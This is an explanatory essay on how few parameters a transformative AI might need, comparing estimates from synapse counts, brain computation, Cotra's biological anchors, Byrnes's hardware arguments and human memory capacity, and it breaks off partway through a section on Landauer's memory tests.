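# The smallest parameter count for transformative AI, and how it compares with the human brain

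## What a smallest parameter count means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces them. Developers usually give a model's size as its parameter count, such as 7 billion. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page explains that the parameters together hold everything the model has learned about language, facts and reasoning.

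The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and people often treat a synapse as the brain's counterpart of a parameter. Published guesses vary widely on how few parameters a network could have and still change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They range from a program that fits on a 1982 computer chip to a model ten times the size of a brain. Much of that spread comes from people using the same words for different quantities.

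### Parameters, tokens and arithmetic

Most of the evidence on model size comes from language models. These models process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. A simple rule picks one, which is added to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. The context window is the longest stretch of tokens the model can take in at once. Most current language models are transformers, in which attention layers carry information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

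A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Applying a parameter to a token takes one multiplication and one addition. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts these as two operations, so a 7-billion-parameter model does roughly 14 billion FLOP for each token. Training takes more computation per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter. The usual estimate for a training run is 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

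These calculations hold for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B uses two of the eight experts in each layer for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as having 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active parameters, the ones used for a given token. A computer has to keep all 47 billion in memory but does only the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter dense model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is sparser, with 8 of 128 experts active in each layer. According to *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), the 6*ND* estimate stays close for such models if *N* counts only active parameters. Anyone looking for the smallest sparse model therefore has to say whether they want to minimize total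 or active parameters.

A synapse loosely resembles a parameter in that it has an adjustable strength and takes part in computation. But a computer can fetch one stored number and use it in a thousand calculations. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) suggests in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the brain may have to store the same information in a thousand synapses to use it in that many calculations. If he is right, the number of synapses overstates how many parameters a network would need for the same knowledge.

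### Where the bar stands

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like common talk of a "fourth industrial revolution".

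Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the organisation's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, counts AI as transformative if it speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She bases this on the industrial revolution, when growth rose from about 0.1% to about 1% a year, she says in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is growth of about 32% a year.

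An economic effect has no parameter count, so Cotra uses a more concrete target, the "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this as a single trained model that would have the required effect if many copies of it were run. Her example is a virtual human who can do whatever a person can do in a remote job, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She told Filan that this would be enough but is probably a little more than the definition requires, since a model could make up for gaps with superhuman skill elsewhere. Being able to do most paid remote work is a similar standard.

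Byrnes sets a different bar: AI must be able to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Doing remote work across a whole economy draws on wide knowledge of many trades, while von Neumann's kind of science depends more on what Byrnes describes as not knowing how to do a task and then figuring it out. The two bars could therefore require systems of different sizes, and the harder bar does not necessarily require the bigger system. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people had given a median of 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running human-parity AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do what people can do) five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought about one three-thousandth of that, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, was ample for his own, stricter bar. One explanation he considered for the gap is that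 brute force, in the form of a giant version of the language models of early 2023, might pass the Metaculus test, while matching von Neumann would require new ideas.

Such a reversal can occur among the systems that people build, but not between the smallest parameter counts with which any network could pass each test. If every network that passes the hard test also passes the easy one, the minimum for the easy test can't be higher than the minimum for the hard test.

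### Possible, trainable and first

The smallest possible size is the fewest parameters of any network with the required capability, whether or not anyone could find it. The smallest trainable size is the fewest with which known training methods reach that capability. The size of the first system to reach the bar is whatever its developers happened to build. At the date of that first system the three stand in a fixed order:

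smallest possible size ≤ smallest trainable size ≤ size of the first system

Better methods lower the smallest trainable size year by year. They leave the smallest possible size where it was.

All three show up in a toy problem. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers correctly at least 99 times in 100. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to the public on a leaderboard, AdderBoard, where by April 2026 the smallest trained network had 62 parameters. Entrants who set the parameter values by hand instead of training them had got down to 10.

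Training technique accounts for part of the gap, since the smallest trainable size depends partly on how the network is trained. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) got a trained network down to 57 parameters. At 75 parameters, only about one random starting point in ten had produced a network that could add. Zarechnev then used many sums with long chains of carries early in training and phased them out on a fixed schedule. With this change, all three starting points he tried at 74 parameters succeeded.

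The known methods also include distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Distillation often produces a better small model than direct training does, so the easiest way to get a small model may be to train a large one first. Byrnes explains this by arguing that a network needs room while it is learning to keep track of a vast number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, and that a much smaller network can hold the ones that remain afterward.

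Claims about transformative AI mix these quantities, and most are about hardware rather than parameters. Byrnes quotes the boldest claims, which come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk.

| Claim | Quantity it concerns |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence on a 286, a chip from 1982 | Smallest possible size |
| Yudkowsky: human ingenuity might level off at AGI on a 1995 home computer, after a hundred or a thousand years | Smallest trainable size, with methods far beyond today's |
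| Byrnes: 75% likely that one 2023 gaming PC is enough, about three years after the method becomes widely known | Smallest trainable size soon after the first system |
| Cotra, to Filan: a model ten times the size of the brain, if someone had to train it in 2020 | Smallest trainable size with 2020 methods |
| A view that Byrnes disputes: the first AGI will barely run on the world's biggest computing cluster | Size of the first system |

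Yudkowsky and Cotra can both be right, since we can't infer what a 2020 laboratory could have trained from a program that only a superintelligence could write. The claim in the last row, however, is disputed. Its defenders expect the first system to be extremely inefficient. Byrnes replies that people tinker far more on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group might find a much better algorithm and reach the threshold with the hardware it has.

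### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A working example proves an upper bound. If a network with 57 parameters adds correctly, the smallest possible adder has 57 parameters or fewer. A lower bound is much harder to prove, because it requires an argument that nothing smaller could work, including networks nobody has thought of. Zarechnev knew of hand-coded adders with 36 to 40 parameters and labelled that range the "representational floor", but those adders only proved another upper bound, and the 10-parameter adder is well below it.

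The brain also shows that about 100 trillion synapses suffice for human intelligence, so if a synapse does no more than a parameter can, the smallest possible size is at most about 100 trillion parameters. The smallest trainable size could still be larger. Cotra argued to Filan that human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are compared with eyes. Starting from one brain, she divided by ten because a transformative model need not match a whole brain, multiplied by about 100 to allow for clumsy engineering, and arrived at ten brains.

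The amount of information a network must store sets a lower bound on its parameter count. A network of a given design with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) different settings, so it needs at least *K*/*b* parameters to reproduce *K* bits that it can neither look up nor work out. For example, storing a directory of random digits containing 8 billion bits would take at least 500 million parameters at 16 bits each. Nobody knows *K* for transformative AI, and the bound no longer applies if the network is allowed to look things up.

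### Why the smallest possible size has almost no floor

A Turing machine is a fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it, so it can run any program. Very small systems can be Turing-complete, meaning they have this power. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) describes a universal network of fewer than 100,000 simple units. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) describes one with 54 neurons plus a memory that grows on demand. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans and colleagues, 2024) reduces universal computation by a language model to following 2,027 rules.

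If some program would be a transformative AI, a network of 54 neurons could run it from memory. Li and Wang (2025) point out in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that the program does not have to be in memory at the start. A transformer of fixed size could look for it with Levin search, which tries all possible programs, gives shorter ones more time, and solves any search problem as fast as the best algorithm up to a constant factor. That constant grows exponentially with the length of the program, so for any program of interest the search would never finish on a physical computer.

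All of this depends on the memory. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot even do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, while an agent that combines such transformers with memory and simple tools can compute anything computable. Many earlier proofs let the precision or the context window grow with the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that this describes a family of ever larger models instead of one model that somebody could deploy. They add that if the software around a model can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model is, so even a network that contributed nothing would pass. The parameter count would then measure nothing, because the intelligence would be in the code and the memory.

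The proofs also don't help anyone who wants to train a small model. They construct the networks on paper, much as the AdderBoard entrants did with their 10 parameters, and leave open whether training on data would ever produce them.

### What has to be held fixed

A smallest parameter count is meaningful only once its terms are defined, starting with the number of bits in each parameter. With unlimited precision, one parameter could hold a whole library in its digits. Li and Wang avoid this problem by measuring bit-size, the number of parameters times the bits in each. An Intel 286 processor can address 16 megabytes of memory, enough for about 17 million parameters at 8 bits each or 134 million at one bit. Byrnes has a hunch that 16 megabytes can't hold enough knowledge for human-level work at either precision.

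A model that can search the web and keep notes can store less in its parameters, just as a human worker with a computer can remember less, so a fair comparison gives both the same aids. Any specialised program that comes with the model should count towards its size.

Thinking longer can make up for having fewer parameters, but it can make a model too slow. In Li and Wang's construction, imitating a machine that takes *t* steps and uses *s* cells of tape requires a number of tokens proportional to *t* × *s*. A million steps on a thousand cells would take roughly a billion tokens, or about four months at 100 tokens a second. A remote worker that slow would not speed up the economy, which is why Cotra's virtual human has to be about as quick and as cheap as a person. Byrnes also specifies a speed in each forecast, with human speed for the 2023 gaming PC and at least a fifth of human speed for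 the 2033 model, which he thought 85% likely to be enough.

The smallest parameter count may depend most on how wide a range of tasks the system must do. By Byrnes's estimate, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play superhuman chess, though even a honey bee has around a billion synapses. Chess needs almost no knowledge of the world, far less than doing paid work in every trade. The definition of transformative AI also allows for a collection of small, specialised models. A hundred models with a billion parameters each could then count as 1 billion parameters, the number needed to run one of them, or as 100 billion, the total that has to be stored across the economy.

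## Estimates from synapses and brain computation

The simplest brain-based estimate assumes one parameter for every synapse. With 100 trillion synapses, the model would be about 570 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. More careful estimates start from how much arithmetic the brain does. They end up near the same number, though partly for reasons that have little to do with how small a network could be.

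### Counting synapses

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. Each is 200 to 500 nanometres wide and visible only under an electron microscope, and synapses begin to decay soon after death. Neuroscientists therefore multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. Azevedo and colleagues estimated in 2009 that an adult male brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a standard textbook by Kandel and colleagues puts the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons up to 100 billion and reports that most estimates of the total number of synapses fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

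Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that 10¹⁴ is a much better guess than 10¹⁵. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounds up several quantities. That calculation also gives every neuron the thousands of synapses typical of pyramidal cells, the large neurons of the cortex.

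The distribution of neurons across the brain supports him. Roughly 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and nearly all of those have only four or five inputs each. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons. Even with 10,000 synapses each, they would have 1.6×10¹⁴ in total. Carlsmith also cites an estimate of 1.8×10¹⁴ to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses from the research group AI Impacts. One parameter per synapse therefore means something like 100 to 300 trillion parameters, and a quadrillion is probably too many.

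### How much arithmetic the brain does

Carlsmith's report estimates how many FLOP/s, rather than how many parameters, would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. In his main approach, the mechanistic method, he assumes that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced those signals could therefore leave out the rest of the biology.

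Most of the signals in question are spikes. When the voltage of a neuron crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, and a spike travels down to its synapses. Each synapse then raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Carlsmith multiplies three quantities:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷

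Many older estimates assumed up to 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, mainly because of the energy spikes use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex have enough energy to average only about 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings tend to show higher rates, but electrodes may pick up active cells more easily than silent ones. At rates as low as Lennie's, few synapses are in use at any instant, which makes the brain more like a sparse model than a dense one.

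The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers only adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 includes the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, plus a margin that Carlsmith adds for anything else he may have missed.

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. Simple "integrate-and-fire" models take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range, and he finds it plausible that learning and the brain's other kinds of signaling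 would not add much.

Carlsmith's central judgement is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ below 10%. He stresses that neuroscience has reached no consensus on any of this, and he gives less weight to three other methods:

- **Functional method:** take a part of the brain whose job engineers can already reproduce, and scale up. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations a second, which gave him 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith doubts that the retina is typical.
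- **Limit method:** physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's 20 watts can pay for at most about 2×10²² such operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the true requirement is higher than this kind of ceiling.
- **Communication method:** estimate how fast the brain moves messages between its parts, then apply the ratio of messages to arithmetic in ordinary computers. AI Impacts got 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s this way, and Carlsmith did not vet the result.

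Published estimates of the brain's computation vary far more than Carlsmith's range. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Much of the difference comes from how much biological detail the estimators want to copy. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a particular brain. The three levels of detail that their workshop participants found most plausible would require 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

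Byrnes thinks even Carlsmith's range is too high, because simulating a machine's parts takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's emulator, which aimed to reproduce the console exactly, struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes expects a similar reduction, perhaps by a factor of 100, if engineers understand the brain's learning methods and write them directly for silicon chips. He admits that he doesn't justify that number.

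### From arithmetic to parameters

Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's figures for a larger forecast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) converted an estimate of the brain's computation into a model size and then into a parameter count. Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one brain and estimated that a transformative model would use ten times as much, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed.

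Converting computation into a parameter count requires an estimate of how much computation each parameter uses per second. In typical networks a parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass, which is one run through the network from input to output. Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second to be enough, and checked this in three ways. Synapses are active 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds correspond to 4 to 10 actions a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so 10¹⁶ FLOP per second implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra expected developers to prefer fewer parameters, since smaller models need less training data, so she divided 10¹⁶ by about 30 and centred her distribution at 3×10¹⁴ parameters.

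This parameter count is close to the number of synapses, but the agreement is weak evidence. Carlsmith multiplied synapses by their activity to get FLOP/s, and Cotra then divided by a similar rate of activity per parameter, so the calculation largely returns the synapse count it started from.

The parameter estimate also depends on how many tokens equal one second of human thought. A dense language model does about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so 10¹⁶ FLOP can run a model with 1.25 quadrillion parameters if a second of thought equals four tokens, but only 50 trillion if it equals 100.

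*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses the same neuroscience more cautiously. It leaves out Cotra's factor of ten and assumes that one forward pass does one second of the brain's work at 10 FLOP per parameter. Carlsmith's range then becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. The essay roughly doubles this, because a network trained with as little compute as possible has to be larger than one trained until it stops improving. It presents the result, 2×10¹² to 2×10¹⁶, as an upper bound for tasks a person can do in a second, and most such tasks probably use a small part of the brain.

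### A much smaller anchor

Cotra also considered an estimate 400,000 times smaller, based on the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which holds two bits because it can take four values, for a total of 750 megabytes. Under her genome anchor hypothesis, a transformative model has about one parameter per byte, or 750 million. She allowed three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction, from 750,000 to 750 billion parameters. The reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers may be able to do the same. Such a model would still do 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, so each parameter would take part in more than ten million operations every second.

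Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a network soon. She argued that if small networks that do a lot of computation per parameter were easy to train, researchers would already have used them to save money. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so on this hypothesis a network that could learn new video games quickly should have cost only about $2.25 million to train, but nobody had one in 2020. She found the genome more believable as a guide to how much slow, long-run training an ordinary large network would need.

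The genome also leaves out most of what an adult knows. It specifies how to grow a brain, which then learns for decades. A model that started with 750 million parameters would need somewhere to store what it learned afterwards, as people do mainly in their synapses. If the learned values also count as parameters, the genome anchor may give a parameter count no smaller than the brain's.

Cotra combined this hypothesis with five others. Three assume a network roughly the size of the brain and differ in the training horizon, meaning how long a model must act before anyone can tell how well it did. The lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, and the evolution hypothesis starts from the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons.

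| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight | Central parameter count | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Not specified | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about 30 seconds | 20% | 3×10¹⁴ | 10³¹ |
| Genome | 10% | 7.5×10⁸ | 3×10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 30% | 3×10¹⁴ | 3×10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 15% | 3×10¹⁴ | 10³⁸ |
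| Evolution | 10% | Not specified | 10⁴¹ |
| None of these is enough | 10% | Not specified | Higher still |

Brain-sized networks thus account for 65% of the weight. Each row also covers a wide range, because Cotra thought a transformative model could plausibly need a thousand times more or less computation than her central estimate.

Events since 2020 have tested Cotra's dates more than her parameter counts. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. By 2022 she had shortened her own timeline to 2040. In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges even the 2040s too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but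 the real figure was about 3. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the corrected numbers into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, it gave a date of 2030.

This correction barely tests the parameter estimate. Cotra estimates that a model ten times smaller needs about a hundred times less training computation, because it also needs less data. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that saving brings the date forward by only about two years. A forecast can therefore be wrong about the model's size by a factor of ten or more and still be nearly right about the date.

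### What one synapse is worth

The estimates so far treat a neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues challenged this in a 2020 preprint, which the journal *Neuron* published in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. As Carlsmith recounts, they needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

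Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central figure for the brain. His breakdown also implies that the network has about 9 million parameters for one neuron. The first layer, which connects 1,278 inputs to 128 channels through filters 35 steps long, has 5.7 million, and the other six layers have 3.4 million in total. The network therefore has about 7,000 parameters for each input. At the same ratio, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 7×10¹⁷ parameters.

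This probably greatly overstates how many parameters are needed. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. The 9 million parameters also mostly describe how one type of cell behaves, so in principle a simulated brain could store them once, use them for every cell of that type, and store only the synapse strengths separately for each cell. Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer itself, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast.

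Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the shape of a neuron's dendrites limits how much it can compute. Dendrites are branches that receive the neuron's inputs and can combine and transform them. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more transformations than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a plain neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP per update, and one with ten branches that each transform their own share takes 1,120. Even a branch for every input would raise the FLOP count only about elevenfold. But if a computer has to update the branches every millisecond while spikes are rare, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could multiply Carlsmith's FLOP estimate by a similar factor. Even then, each branch would add at most a few parameters.

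As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons perform the computations of whole networks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical it would work.

Other considerations suggest that a synapse is worth less than one parameter. A synapse may store only a few bits, and the brain may repeat the same information in many places. The clearest case is vision. An artificial vision network can learn one edge detector and apply the same parameters to every part of an image. The visual cortex, about 18% of the neocortex, consists of many small units (hundreds of thousands, Byrnes thinks) that each process a tiny part of the visual field, and each must learn to detect edges separately.

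Much of the brain also serves purposes that a remote worker or a scientist could do without, such as smell and muscle control. Byrnes estimates that removing these would save perhaps only a factor of two. He sees more room for improvement in the brain's overall design. People have done science for a few centuries at most, so evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to it. The brain may also have extra synapses because a person learns from far less data than a language model does. Both considerations are reasons to expect a figure below 100 trillion parameters, though neither yields a defensible estimate.

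### Worms, bees and crows

The worm *C. elegans* suggests that a synapse count explains little about a brain's abilities. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. Any laptop could run a network with 7,000 parameters, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers lack knowledge of what the cells do.

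Cotra used animals as a rough check on her framework. It implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. If a honey bee has a billion synapses, GPT-3 had 175 times as many parameters. But how a model compares with an animal depends on the task. GPT-3 could write fluent English, which no mouse can do, but it could not fly to a field and back, as a bee can.

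*How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compares bees and models on a task both can do, learning to classify images from a few examples. The models matched the bees with about a thousandth of the computation. One commenter, who thought the test had favoured the models, guessed that a transformative model would need a twentieth of the computation of a human brain, and called the guess wild. Cotra's central figure was ten times the brain's computation, so the guess is 200 times lower. With her ratio of computation to parameters, it would reduce the model from 300 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The guess extrapolates a very long way from one insect's performance on one visual task, but it shows how much the parameter count depends on the assumed efficiency of artificial networks.

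Christiano made a bolder argument in 2018, which Byrnes quotes. A computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human, though people once thought that chess drew on the whole of human intelligence. Christiano said that science surely makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people by a wide margin at both.

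The chess half of the argument holds up if one counts parameters. Byrnes based his ceiling of 50 million on two informal estimates for DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, of 23 million and 46 million parameters. He assumed that AlphaZero, the related program that plays chess, is about the same size. The ceiling is a twentieth of the number of synapses in a honey bee's brain and a two-millionth of the number in a human's. But AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions a second, so it did a great deal of computation despite having few parameters.

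The part about crows is a conjecture about what science requires. A crow has one to two billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 1 trillion to 20 trillion synapses in total, so a crow-sized network would be 5 to 100 times smaller than one with 100 trillion parameters. Chess has fixed rules, a small board and a clear winner, so a program can train on millions of games against itself. A scientist has to decide what is worth finding out and may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. The history of chess shows that people can badly overestimate how much brain a task needs, but it can't be used to measure the overestimate for science.

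### Enough or necessary

Carlsmith compares his work to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. A builder who studies that bridge might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but the minimum could be far lower, because one example doesn't show the limits of bridge-building. Likewise, the range of 100 to 300 trillion synapses is an upper bound on the smallest possible size, and the brain provides no lower bound. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's method on similar grounds, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it.

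People who expect engineers to need a model at least as large as the brain usually mean the smallest size that can be trained. Byrnes describes the view that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, as if it had trained a learning algorithm on millions of lifetimes, so engineers without that machinery would have to make up for it with scale. He mostly rejects this view because he thinks a small team could find the important design choices by trial and error.

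Chimpanzees are some evidence that brain size matters. They have about a third as many neurons as people, in a brain of much the same design, and they do no science. A brain of that size, with that design and upbringing, is evidently not enough for science. But human reasoning appeared quickly by evolutionary standards, apparently in large part because an existing brain got larger, so the design has probably not had time to become efficient.

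Christiano's views suggest that the answer depends on how much the network has to do. He told Carlsmith that he expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, a network that had to match people at everything would need at least nearly as much computation as a human brain, but one built only for science might still need no more than a crow's brain performs.

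## How much information a human brain stores

Byrnes suspects that most of the brain's 100 trillion synapses repeat information that other synapses also hold, since a brain may need a thousand synapses for information that a computer stores once. If so, a network could store what a person knows in far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

Estimates of how much information a human brain stores range from a little over 100 megabytes to about 60 terabytes, a factor of roughly half a million. The low estimates come from testing what people remember, and the high ones from measuring synapses.

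### Comparing the cortex with GPT-3

Byrnes arrived at a figure between these extremes in 2023 by comparing the brain with a language model. His argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* has four steps:

1. At least 10% or so of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. He bases this share on brain scans and on what people lose when particular areas are damaged.
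2. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. Byrnes guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 GB with only a minor loss of performance.
3. He guesses that the compressed model would still hold a hundred times more information on those subjects than any one person. A person would then have about 1 GB of it, or roughly 10¹⁰ bits.
4. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds ten times as much, or 10 GB.

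Byrnes offered 10 GB, or about 10¹¹ bits, as a rough ceiling. Divided among 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 0.001 bits per synapse. As a check, he calculated that a person would have to retain 100 bits every second for 25 years to accumulate 10 GB, which seemed to him too fast, if anything.

Byrnes argues that the other 90% of the cortex, which deals with sight, sound and movement, need not hold much more. He says separate networks can already recognise speech, produce it, pick out objects in images and control robots at least decently, and he believes each of them would compress to less than a gigabyte.

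The third step matters most and has the least support. If GPT-3 stored only ten times as much knowledge as a person, the total would rise to 100 GB. Byrnes says he is open to arguments that his guess is far off. A commenter on his essay objected that the step nearly assumes its own conclusion, because it presupposes that a 2022 language model already stores everything needed for human-level language ability. How much information that ability requires is the hardest part of the question.

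Knowledge of language probably takes up very little of the gigabyte. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated what an adult English speaker has learned about the language. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, each with about 10 bits for its sound, 300 for its meaning and 2 for how common it is. Grammar added only about 700 bits. The total was 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Byrnes's 10¹⁰ bits are 800 times as many, so nearly all of them would have to be facts about the world. The 300 bits for a meaning are enough to tell an accordion from most other things, but they don't cover everything a person knows about accordions.

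### Kim Peek and the correction to 100 GB

A reader, Gunnar Zarncke, pointed Byrnes to Kim Peek, an American savant who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, including phone books. At one megabyte per book, that is 9 GB, just under Byrnes's 10 GB ceiling for a brain. Byrnes thought that this much ordinary English text might compress to about 3 GB, but phone books are harder to compress, and he did not know whether Peek could have memorised random letters just as well. In June 2024 he called his original claim "pretty shaky" and raised the ceiling to 100 GB, or about 0.01 bits per synapse.

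Peek's case is better evidence of how much a brain can hold than of how much a worker or a scientist needs to hold, since most people do their jobs without remembering a single page of a phone book. Zarncke noted that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had read.

Despite the correction, Byrnes thought it 75% likely that one 2023 gaming PC could run human-level AI. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can read 10 GB a hundred times a second. 100 GB would not fit in its 24 GB of memory, but Byrnes had left room for error, and he suspects that any one thought uses only a small part of what a brain stores. People often need a hint before they can recall something they know, which would not happen if the brain searched all its memories several times a second.

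### Memory tests and the speed of behaviour

In a 1986 paper, Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, used memory tests rather than a count of synapses to estimate how much information people store. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came through. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took true-or-false or multiple-choice tests, which can detect even a vague memory. Often a second group took the same test without having studied the material, so that he could subtract what people could get right by intelligent guessing. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

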